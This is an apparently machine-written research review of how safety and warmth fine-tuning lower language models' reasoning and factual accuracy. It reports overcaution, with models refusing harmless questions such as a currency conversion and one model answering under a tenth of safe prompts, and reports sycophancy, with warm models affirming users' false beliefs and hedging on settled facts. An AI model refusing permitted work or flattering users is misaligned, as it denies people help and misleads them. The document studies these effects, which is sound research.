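Jeung and colleagues trained the DeepSeek 7B and 8B models on both kinds of data. DirectRefusal again made the 7B model clearly less accurate. Its score fell from 94.8% to 85.0% on MATH500 and from 54.6% to 38.9% on GPQA, and it solved 8 AIME24 problems instead of 14. With SafeChain, it lost 2.2 points on MATH500, 5.1 points on GPQA and one AIME24 problem, all drops small enough to be due to chance. The 8B model lost about 4 points on MATH500 with either dataset.

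MMLU scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points in all four cases, while most of the reasoning scores fell. MMLU depends more on recall than competition mathematics does, which suggests that the training interfered with long reasoning but had little effect on factual knowledge.

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with LoRA, a lighter form of training that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They also averaged eight answers to each question. The table shows the change in average accuracy over AIME24, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA. Its last two columns show the share of prompts each model refused on XSTest, a test made of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones.

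| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Change after DirectRefusal (points) | Change after SafeChain (points) | Harmless prompts refused before (%) | Refused after DirectRefusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0 | −4.3 | −5.1 | 5.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.9 | −0.9 | −3.9 | 1.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.1 | +1.9 | +2.6 | 0.4 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 53.8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
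| DeepSeek 7B | 69.2 | −1.5 | +0.1 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 67.7 | −4.7 | −3.6 | 0.4 | 50.0 |

All of these losses are much smaller than the 31 points that Huang and colleagues measured for DirectRefusal. The lighter training is a likely reason, though Lee and colleagues also used smaller models and took their harmful prompts from a different collection. SafeChain seemed less damaging than DirectRefusal in the earlier work, but here it lowered accuracy about as much or more on three of the four Qwen3 sizes. It also made some of those models less safe. On the StrongReject test, the share of harmful answers from Qwen3 4B rose from 8% to 41%.

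The apparent gain for Qwen3 8B may not reflect better reasoning. With DirectRefusal, the whole improvement came from GPQA, where the score rose by 8.7 points. All six safety methods in the study raised that score by at least 7 points, including one that trains only a short opening phrase. Something other than weak reasoning, such as the form of the model's answers, may have lowered its GPQA score before safety training.

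Both teams were promoting their own methods, so they had no incentive to get the best results from DirectRefusal and SafeChain. But Lee and colleagues report better results for DirectRefusal than its creators do, so bias probably doesn't explain the differences. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes DirectRefusal as restoring refusals with a possibly substantial loss of reasoning ability. That's fair for full fine-tuning, where *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports an even larger loss on a smaller version of s1.1. With light training, the loss depends on the model and is sometimes close to zero.

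### Refusals or short reasoning

DirectRefusal trains the model both to refuse and to stop thinking after one sentence, and either change could lower a mathematics score. Over five passes, s1.1-32B was trained on the same six-word thought 5,000 times.

Huang and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of the refusals from that of the short reasoning, because they trained no model on equally short, harmless answers. Such a model would have served as a placebo control, with the same amount and format of training but no refusals. They could have trained it on 1,000 easy, harmless questions, each paired with a fixed thought, such as "I can answer this question right away!", and a short correct answer. If its accuracy had also fallen to around 32%, the short reasoning would have caused the drop, whereas if it had stayed near 63%, the refusals would have.

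SafeChain cannot replace this control. Its responses are longer than DirectRefusal's, but they also come from a different source, answer different prompts and vary from one example to the next. Training on them was also much less effective at producing refusals, so the smaller loss of accuracy might reflect weaker safety training.

Jiang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of length. They compared SafeChain with GPT-3.5 answers to the same 40,000 prompts, which averaged 250 tokens instead of 1,049 and contained no long reasoning. After training on the short answers, the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. After training on SafeChain, it was 39.6%. The 8B model lost 16.6 points on MATH500 with the short answers and 3.4 with SafeChain. More than half of the training prompts were harmless, and the 7B model trained on short answers refused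 only 8.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest. It therefore lost much of its programming ability without learning to refuse everything, which suggests that the short answers were a major cause. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate length, because the short answers also came from a different model and taught the 7B model to handle harmful requests far more safely.

Cutting reasoning short lowers accuracy even without additional training. Jiang and colleagues describe ZeroThink, which inserts an empty reasoning section so that the model has to answer immediately. Jeung and colleagues applied it to the original DeepSeek 32B model, and average accuracy on AIME24, GPQA and MATH500 fell from 74.9% to 55.2%. Accuracy on GPQA alone fell by 13.1 points. Huang and colleagues had measured a loss of 15.2 points on that test when they trained the same model with DirectRefusal. The comparison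 is loose because the baselines differ, but it shows that skipping the reasoning could account for most of a loss that size.

ZeroThink also reduced the 32B model's harmful score, averaged over two tests, from 25.9% to 3.0%. Skipping its reasoning thus makes a model both safer and less accurate, with no change to its weights. Some of the apparent trade-off between safety and ability may be an effect of reasoning less.

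Direct evidence also shows that DirectRefusal makes models think less on harmless problems. Jeung and colleagues found that the models they trained on it spent much less time on the reasoning tests than the originals did. Huang and colleagues don't report how long their models' reasoning was on the benchmarks or how often the models refused to answer, so readers can't check whether the same thing happened to s1.1-32B.

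But brevity is not the whole explanation. Jeung and colleagues used the same settings to train three versions of the DeepSeek 8B model, each to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with a different short, fixed phrase.

| Opening phrase | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 90.4 | 44.4 | 53.3 |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 84.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" | 75.8 | 42.9 | 36.7 |
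| "I think it's a harmful request" | 47.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 |

All three phrases are short, but training on the two that signal refusal or danger lowers MATH500 accuracy far more than training on the neutral one. The differences on GPQA are small enough to be noise. In one example, a model trained on a refusal phrase used it on a currency conversion problem and declined to give financial advice. The model trained on the neutral phrase also mentioned safety, but went on to solve the problem.

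This is over-refusal, and the model may still be able to do the mathematics. Over-refusal could also be part of what happened to s1.1-32B, but the published scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers.

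## Safety training that preserves reasoning, and what it shows about the cause

The losses from DirectRefusal could have come from the refusals or from the short reasoning. Researchers have since found several ways to teach refusal with much smaller losses in accuracy, and these methods also help identify the cause. If a model refuses just as reliably and still reasons well, then learning to refuse didn't have to damage its reasoning, and the earlier losses may have come from whatever part of the training the researchers changed.

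### Refusals in the model's own words

Safety training data usually comes from other models or from people. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie and colleagues propose that imitating this unfamiliar writing pulls a model away from its normal way of reasoning. They tested this by having the model rewrite each thought and each answer separately in its own words, then training it on the result. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task, they kept the original.

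They fully fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the model in the original safety-tax experiment, on three datasets. The first was DirectRefusal. The second came from *STAR-1*, in which Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 the relevant safety policy, had it reason about harmful requests, and kept 1,000 of the best responses out of 41,000. The third, R1-ACT, teaches the model to assess in fixed steps whether a request is harmful. All figures are percentages.

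| Training data | GPQA | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average accuracy | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, reworded | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, reworded | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 | 98.1 |
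| R1-ACT | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, reworded | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 98.4 |

Rewording DirectRefusal recovered about 30 of the 39 points lost, and the model remained almost as safe. The harmful requests and the decision to refuse them were the same in both versions, so they can't account for most of the loss.

Short reasoning may not explain the accuracy loss either. In the researchers' example, the stock thought "I should not answer this question!" becomes "For safety, I must not answer this question," which is only two words longer. If that example is typical, the model recovered most of its accuracy while still learning to refuse after a single sentence. But rewording also removed the repetition, since the original data contains the same thought 1,000 times. The damage could have come from the unfamiliar wording or from repeating one sentence. Having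 a different model reword each thought would help distinguish these causes, because the text would be varied but still unfamiliar.

Rewording helped much less with STAR-1, whose reasoning was already long and varied. Average accuracy rose by 3.4 points, mostly because of MATH500. But on MMLU-Pro, by far the largest of the four tests, accuracy fell from 11.0% to 7.6%, a drop of about nine standard errors.

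The team also repeated the DirectRefusal comparison on s1.1-32B, the model used in the original experiment. Average accuracy was 68.4% before training, 47.0% after training on the original data and 60.1% after training on the reworded data. With the original data, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 18 points, whereas Huang and colleagues had measured a 43-point drop with the same model and dataset, so the direction of the effect is more dependable than its size.

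### Answers cut off at 5,000 tokens

The reasoning model's MMLU-Pro score is oddly low even before safety training, at 28.7%. Xie and colleagues report 57.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. Reasoning training is unlikely to have erased half of a model's knowledge.

A more likely explanation is the researchers' limit of 5,000 tokens for the thinking and the answer together. A reasoning model can reach that limit before it gives an answer, leaving nothing to mark as correct. A chat model usually answers within a few hundred tokens and never reaches the limit. If the reasoning model were exactly as accurate as the chat model whenever it finished, and the limit cut off half of its answers, it would score 57.4% × 0.5 = 28.7%, the figure in the table.

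This remains an inference, because the paper and its appendices don't include the lengths of the answers or the number that the limit cut off. Other measurements support it. Wang and colleagues found almost no gap on MMLU-Pro between a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model (49.3%) and the same Qwen chat model (51.2%).

Some scores in the table are also too low to come from simply not knowing the answers. Random guessing gets about 10% right on MMLU-Pro, but the model trained on R1-ACT scored 4.3%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. R1-ACT may have taught it to do that, since 859 of the dataset's 959 examples end with an empty answer section.

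The limit can make the measured accuracy loss too large or too small. If training makes a model think longer, more of its responses are cut off, which looks like lost ability. Shorter thinking reduces cut-offs, which can hide a loss or even look like an improvement. DirectRefusal shortens reasoning, so it could reduce MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than the table suggests.

The main result holds despite this problem. The untouched model scored above 80% on MATH500 and GSM8K, so the limit can't have cut off many of its answers. DirectRefusal lowered those two scores by 71 and 54 points, and rewording recovered 55 and 45 of those points. The scoring also had some other fault. Xie and colleagues report only 19.2% on MATH500 for the Qwen chat model, which scored 65.2% in Wang and colleagues' tests. A grader that missed correct answers could explain that gap, but the length limit can't.

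### Does unfamiliar text cause the loss?

Xie and colleagues looked for a direct link between unfamiliar training data and lost accuracy. They first trained s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal data. As they increased the number of examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, and the model's solutions to MATH500 problems became less similar to those it had written before training. Next they kept the number of examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had reworded. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none reworded to 66.4% with all reworded, and the solutions became more similar to the original ones.

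This evidence has two problems. Training on 600 unaltered examples seems to have produced 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other, which suggests large variation between runs. More seriously, the researchers measured similarity by comparing the model's math solutions before and after training, instead of comparing the training data with the model's own writing. A model that has stopped solving problems will write different solutions, so the similarity score partly measures the damage it is supposed to explain.

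Lee and colleagues measured the perplexity of the data. A perplexity of 2 means the model was on average as unsure of each next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. In their method, ThinkSafe, the model writes its own safety data. The researchers tell it that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They save its reasoning and refusal, then train it on these without the instruction. The model also answers harmless prompts as usual, and a safety classifier filters out unsafe responses. This raised Qwen3 4B's average accuracy from 74.5% to 77.2% and cut its harmful answers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 38.2% to 9.6%.

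STAR-1 was less familiar to Qwen3 1.7B than the self-written data, with a perplexity of 7.35 compared with 1.55, but it did not reduce accuracy more. The model's accuracy was 64.9% before training, 64.4% after training on the self-written data, and 65.0% after training on STAR-1. This suggests that unfamiliar text alone is not enough to cause harm, though both runs used LoRA, the lighter form of training.

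In another experiment in the same study, however, Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy fell by 22.6 points, to about 42%, after the researchers trained it on responses written by a DeepSeek model of similar size. The DeepSeek model itself scored 53.8%, so Qwen had not simply copied a weaker reasoner. Training the DeepSeek model on the stronger Qwen model's responses also lowered its accuracy. The responses used in this experiment included long reasoning about many harmless prompts, while STAR-1 contains only 1,000 examples. Perhaps unfamiliar text seriously reduces accuracy only when there is a lot of it, or when it also replaces the model's normal way of handling ordinary questions.

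### Smaller changes to the weights

The same data can also lower accuracy by very different amounts depending on how strongly the developer trains on it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered reasoning accuracy by an average of only 1.1% over five models, and the 7B model went from 60.4% to 57.4%. In Xie and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell 17 points when a model of the same size was trained on the same dataset with a learning rate five times as high. The starting model, the tests and the answer limit also differed, so the learning rate is only the most likely cause.

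Much of the safety training may be unnecessary. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on ten DirectRefusal examples, its share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 89.3%. With 1,000 examples, it reached 99.5%. Ten STAR-1 examples worked as well as 1,000. The researchers argue that the model already recognizes harmful requests and needs only a little training to act on that knowledge. But ten DirectRefusal examples were also enough to cause over-refusal, and the resulting model refused about half of the harmless questions in XSTest.

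Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data unchanged and restricted what training could do to the weights. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r) BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the strength of the change. With r = 1, the whole update is one column multiplied by one row. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, training then adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

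The researchers trained DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning again made them safer and less accurate. Rank-one LoRA made them about as safe while keeping accuracy close to the original on AIME, GPQA and two programming tests, with slight drops in a few cases. The refusals and the one-sentence thought were identical in both conditions, so neither is enough to cause a large loss. The researchers suggest that refusing requires changing very few directions, and that full fine-tuning disturbs many others. The benefit did not extend to ordinary chat models.

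Light training can also preserve accuracy because the model learns nothing from it. When Xie and colleagues used a compressed form of LoRA with the original DirectRefusal data, average accuracy held at 58.0%, but the share of safe responses was 38.3%, the same as before training. With the reworded data and the same method, the model reached 98.7% safe responses and 59.2% accuracy, so only the second run improved safety without reducing accuracy.

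### Steering updates away from general abilities

LoRA limits how many directions an update can use. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that restricts safety training to directions that general tasks don't rely on.

A layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W. The researchers run general text through the original model and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K, so the layer's outputs are WK. If training adds an update Δ to the weights, the outputs become

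(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK.

If ΔK = 0, the layer's output on the general text does not change, however large Δ is. The null space in the method's name is the set of updates that satisfy this condition.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the second input is always zero on general text. A weight update of (0.3, 0.4) would change the layer's output on that text because it changes the first input's weight by 0.3. Replacing the update with (0, 0.4) removes this effect but still changes the output for any prompt that makes the second input nonzero. The method depends on harmful requests making the second input nonzero.

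Real layers have thousands of inputs, so the researchers find the unused directions by computing the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how much the general text uses it. They keep the directions with eigenvalues of at most 0.0005 as the columns of a matrix Û. At every training step, they replace the gradient G, which determines how the weights move, with

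G′ = GÛÛᵀ.

They also prove that a small enough step of this kind doesn't work against the safety objective, because the inner product of the old and new gradients equals ‖GÛ‖², a squared length, which can't be negative.

The method protects general abilities only approximately, since small eigenvalues are not zero. It also protects only the abilities needed for the sampled text, here 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and programming.

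The training uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a classifier scores their safety, and the training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For comparison, it includes W-DOOR, an earlier method that trains the model towards safe responses and away from harmful ones.

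| Training | Harmful answers on HarmBench | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 70.3 | 57.9 | 37.2 |
| Null-space method | 0.5 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 75.1 |

Two models with the same rate of harmful answers on HarmBench differ by 38 points in mathematics. A gap that large is hard to attribute to what the models learned to refuse.

Niu and colleagues also ran GRPO without the projection, and the model became safe but lost general ability. Adding a KL penalty, as in InstructGPT's training, protected the model's abilities but weakened the safety gains. In their visualization, the null-space method moved the weights further than either alternative, so the direction of the change seems to matter more than its size. On the other model they tested, Llama3-8B, the method lowered the win rate on an instruction-following test from 96.2% to 93.2%.

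Those experiments used ordinary chat models. Sun and colleagues applied a related idea to reasoning models in SAVeR². At each step they compute one gradient for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they remove the conflicting part:

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

If the reasoning gradient is g_r = (1, 0) and the safety gradient is g_s = (−0.5, 1), their inner product is −0.5 and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 1). To a first approximation, a safety step using the corrected gradient doesn't lower reasoning performance.

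Average accuracy over five tests rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for the 1.5B model, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for the 7B model, and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for the 14B model. The 7B model fell further on one of the tests, LiveCodeBench, from 39.8% to 33.7%, a difference of ten problems out of 166, or about 1.1 standard errors. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. MMLU has thousands of questions, so a drop of that size is probably real.

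It is unclear how much the projection contributes, because SAVeR² also trains on mathematics, programming and general questions, which could offset a loss of accuracy. Removing the projection lowered MATH500 accuracy from 93.1% to 90.6%, a drop of about 1.4 standard errors. Removing the reasoning data had the same effect on that test.

### Safety examples in a full training mixture

Most of these experiments add safety training to a finished model as a separate stage. A developer can also mix safety examples into the rest of the training data, as *Tulu 3* (2024) does in its open recipe for turning pretrained Llama models into assistants. Its developers removed the safety data from the supervised fine-tuning mixture and trained again. Apart from safety, most skills stayed roughly the same, and the developers concluded that the safety data was "generally orthogonal" to the rest. This is the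 most realistic test of whether safety examples themselves harm other skills, although it covers only the supervised stage and does not rule out small losses in particular skills.

*AgentAlign* (2025) describes safety training for models that carry out tasks with software tools. When the researchers removed the harmless requests from the training data, only refusals remained, so the model had no examples of when to help. Its performance on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%. Part of that drop occurred because the model refused more of those tasks, not because it had become less able to do them.

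### The refusal or the way of teaching it

The cleanest comparison comes from Lee and colleagues, who deleted the reasoning from the refusals in their self-written data but kept the same harmful prompts, final refusals and answers to harmless prompts. Without the reasoning, Qwen3 4B's average accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 77.2% with it. The effect was much smaller for DeepSeek 8B (64.1% compared with 67.6%) and Qwen3 0.6B (42.0% compared with 44.0%). DeepSeek 8B and Qwen3 4B were also less safe without the reasoning. The way a model is taught to refuse can therefore lower its accuracy by up to 19 points, even when it is taught to refuse the same prompts.

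This seems to conflict with the result for DirectRefusal, which lowered the same Qwen3 4B's score by only 0.2 points under LoRA even though its reasoning examples are one sentence long. The amount of training may explain the difference, since DirectRefusal has 1,000 examples and the ThinkSafe data has tens of thousands. The ThinkSafe examples also alternate between long reasoning and none. The researchers suspect that this switching disrupts the model's tendency to reason, but they have not tested it separately.

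*RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests the opposite case, in which models are trained on many refusals, but gently. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoned refusals to 15,000 harmful prompts, and the researchers trained five smaller DeepSeek models on them. They made one pass through the data, at a tenth of the learning rate used in the original safety-tax experiment, and included no harmless prompts. Each cell below shows the percentage before and after training.

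| Model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | TruthfulQA | Safe XSTest prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 86.3 → 86.4 | 12.0 → 10.2 | 26.8 → 29.9 | 78.4 → 18.4 |
| 7B | 93.7 → 94.9 | 34.3 → 30.7 | 38.5 → 45.8 | 90.0 → 9.6 |
| 8B | 91.3 → 91.7 | 33.1 → 30.1 | 50.8 → 57.2 | 90.8 → 56.8 |
| 14B | 94.9 → 95.9 | 51.8 → 50.0 | 59.8 → 67.0 | 94.0 → 74.8 |
| 32B | 95.9 → 95.7 | 53.0 → 52.4 | 64.3 → 71.9 | 94.0 → 79.2 |

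After training, the 7B model refused nearly nine in ten harmless questions that sounded dangerous, yet it solved as many mathematics problems as before. Together with the LoRA and null-space results, this makes the training method a better explanation for the large losses than refusal itself. Harsh full fine-tuning, repetitive training text and refusals without reasoning all seem to contribute, but no experiment has yet measured how much each one does.

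A smaller loss may remain even with careful training. Zhang and colleagues report that average performance held steady or improved, but their average includes the gains on TruthfulQA. Without that test, the average over the other four, which include AIME and GPQA, fell by between 0.8 and 1.9 points for four of the five models and rose by 1.2 for the 14B model. LiveCodeBench scores fell for all five models. The largest fall is only six problems out of 166, so none is convincing alone, but together they make a small loss in programming ability plausible. Refusals are a much bigger problem for users of the 7B model. It now fully answers fewer than one in ten of the safe prompts, although the researchers call the increase in refusals "slight".

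## Training models to sound warm

Safety training changes which requests a model will answer. Other alignment training aims to change only the tone of the answers. For example, OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic", and the makers of companion apps such as Replika design theirs for friendship. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a model warmer also affects its accuracy, and found that warmer models made more factual errors.

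### Changing the tone and keeping the facts

The researchers took 1,617 conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared publicly. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 responses to sound like a close, supportive friend. They instructed it to use empathy, reassurance and informal language while keeping every factual detail. To check the result, they compared 50 rewritten responses with the originals.

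They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, a small older model, to test whether a response was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than words such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

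The accuracy tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A fourth test, Disinfo, has 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other false claims. The researchers reworded the MedQA questions as ordinary messages, so that "A 15-year-old boy presents with" became "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words, in up to 300 tokens, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

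### How much accuracy fell

Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The simple average of these is 6.8 points. The researchers' main estimate, 7.43 points, comes from a logistic regression:

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = a + 0.427 × warm + test + model,

where p is the probability of a wrong answer and "warm" is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original one. The last two terms allow for differences between tests and between models. The coefficient of 0.427 means that warmth training multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.53. For a model that gets 20% of answers wrong, this raises the error rate to about 28%. For one that gets 8% wrong, it raises the rate to about 12%, which is close to what happened to GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore lost only four points, but made half as many mistakes again.

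The coefficient's standard error of 0.027 is probably too small, because the regression appears to treat all answers as independent although every model answered the same questions. Even if the standard error were three times as large, the coefficient would still be more than five standard errors from zero.

These averages don't match the paper's abstract, which gives the rise in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points". *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), a preprint of the same study, gives more detailed results. The researchers also added statements to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a false belief, which gave 18 conditions in all. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, after warmth training. The last four columns average the four open-ended tests.

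| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Plain questions | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | −8.6 | −1.9 | −0.2 | −13.0 | −5.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.0 | −2.7 | −15.1 | −9.2 | −13.4 | −13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | +1.2 | +0.1 | −9.7 | −20.8 | −13.2 | −27.5 |
| Llama-70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −4.8 | −11.5 | −4.5 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.8 | −4.1 | −2.3 | −6.8 | −6.9 |

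Across all models and conditions, the loss ranged from 0.2 to 27.5 points. It was at least 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The abstract's range therefore seems to describe the worst cases, and a typical loss was smaller.

In the press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". Read literally, that is a relative increase, and it is too low. The average relative increase in the paper is 60%, because the original models made few mistakes on some tests.

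### When the user is sad or mistaken

When the message expressed sadness, with a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the average gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Sadness barely affected the original models. It widened the gap for Qwen-32B and both Llama models but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the average gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

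Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs, whether or not they are correct. Models have this tendency even without training to sound warm. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which models often affirmed users' choices even when users described harmful or illegal behavior.

To see how sycophancy leads to factual errors, Ibrahim and colleagues added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. Sycophancy explains only part of this gap, because the difference was already 7.6 points when users stated no belief. Stating a false belief widened it by the other 3.4 points.

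If a model answers correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer, it contains the knowledge but doesn't use it. Llama-8B is the clearest example. Warmth training barely lowered its accuracy on plain questions, but lowered it by 5 points when the user stated a false belief and by 15 points when the user was also sad.

The researchers acknowledge that people may rarely send messages that combine emotion, personal disclosure and a factual question. If so, the average loss of accuracy in everyday use may be closer to the figure for plain questions.

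### What the standard tests missed

A developer who checked only MMLU and GSM8K would have concluded that warmth training did almost no harm, and would have misjudged which model lost accuracy on plain open-ended questions and by how much. Mistral-Small scored 70.5% on MMLU both before and after the training, while its accuracy on the plain questions fell from 83% to 68%. Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU but almost nothing on the plain questions.

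Llama-8B's lower MMLU score may partly reflect how it worded its answers, since a program searched its text for the chosen option. Cheung and Yang (2026) avoided multiple-choice safety tests in their later study of warmth and safety, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, because warmth training makes models worse at keeping to that format. GPT-4o's 2.1-point loss on MMLU is probably real too, since the confidence intervals before and after training don't overlap, although Ibrahim and colleagues name only Llama-8B as an exception.

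The open-ended tests gave the models more freedom. On MMLU a model must pick one of four options, and on GSM8K the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. In open conversation it can hedge, change the emphasis or skip the reasoning. But the tests also covered different subjects, and the researchers did not ask the same questions in both formats. MedQA would suit that comparison because its questions already exist as a multiple-choice exam.

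### Is accuracy unrelated to warmth?

It is debatable whether all of these errors count as an alignment tax, because some may be part of what the training targets. Many TruthfulQA and Disinfo questions concern popular falsehoods, so a correct answer may contradict the user. The researchers expected this to cause errors, since people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, and a model that learns warm language from human text may also learn this avoidance. If so, some of the errors are part of the warmth the model was trained to show.

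Still, GPT-4o's rewriting instructions were to preserve the facts and to validate users' feelings, not their factual claims. A developer who wants a friendlier medical chatbot does not want worse medical answers. It is reasonable to count these errors as an unintended loss of accuracy, though correcting a sad user is much more closely related to warmth than solving an equation is.

Plain TriviaQA and MedQA questions are better tests of whether accuracy falls on unrelated tasks, because the user states no belief for the model to agree with. Errors rose on both, and MedQA had the largest rise of the four tests. But wording such as "my brother" in the MedQA questions may have led the model to focus on comforting the user rather than on diagnosis.

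The errors also occurred when the user expressed no false belief. In an example from Rocher and colleagues, a user asks whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic, without giving an opinion. The original model answers yes and calls the evidence overwhelming. The warm model doesn't give a plain answer and stresses that there are "lots of differing opinions".

### Refusals, length and marking

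Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the extra errors. Weaker guardrails are unlikely to be the cause, because the warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. The largest change was in Llama-70B, whose refusal rate fell from 95.4% to 93.5%.

Refusals could also have distorted the accuracy scores, since the researchers excluded them from every test except Disinfo, where they counted refusals as correct. The original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts, and the warm version refused 50. The warm model may have answered harder questions that the original refused. But even if it got all the extra questions wrong, they would raise its MedQA error rate by only about four points. Only the two Llama models show this pattern.

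Warm responses were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. In the regression, each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the difference in length accounts for about half a point. After adjusting for length, the effect of warmth was 6.99 points. But the character count includes the reassurance in warm responses, so their reasoning may have shrunk by more than the total did.

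The marking is another source of doubt. GPT-4o's marks matched those of two of the study's authors 90% and 86% of the time, and the two authors' marks matched each other 96% of the time. The researchers don't report agreement separately for warm and original models, so GPT-4o could have marked vague, chatty answers more harshly, although its instructions told it to accept an answer if any part of it was right.

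### Cold training as a placebo

Fine-tuning itself might have caused the errors, regardless of the data's tone. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on a "cold" version of the same conversations. GPT-4o made this version by removing the friendliness from the warm rewrites, leaving concise, neutral text. The cold training serves as a control because it used the same rewriting model and, for the two open models, the same training settings.

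The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Across the 18 conditions, Qwen-32B's accuracy changed by −1.3 to +0.9 points, and Llama-70B's rose by 4 to 8. The warm models made more errors than the cold ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. This is strong evidence that the warm text caused errors that fine-tuning on the same conversations does not cause by itself.

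But cold text is not neutral. Suppose that fine-tuning on these conversations changes accuracy by F, a warm style adds W and a cold style adds C. Then

warm model − original = F + W,
cold model − original = F + C,
warm model − cold model = W − C.

On plain questions, Llama-70B's accuracy fell 4.8 points after warm training and rose 7.1 points after cold training. The 11.9-point difference combines the harm from warmth with any benefit from coldness. If fine-tuning itself had no effect, warmth lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. If it lowered accuracy by 3 points, warmth accounted for only 1.8 points of the drop, and coldness raised accuracy by 10.1. The researchers could have measured the effect of fine-tuning itself by training a model on the original, unrewritten responses, but they did not.

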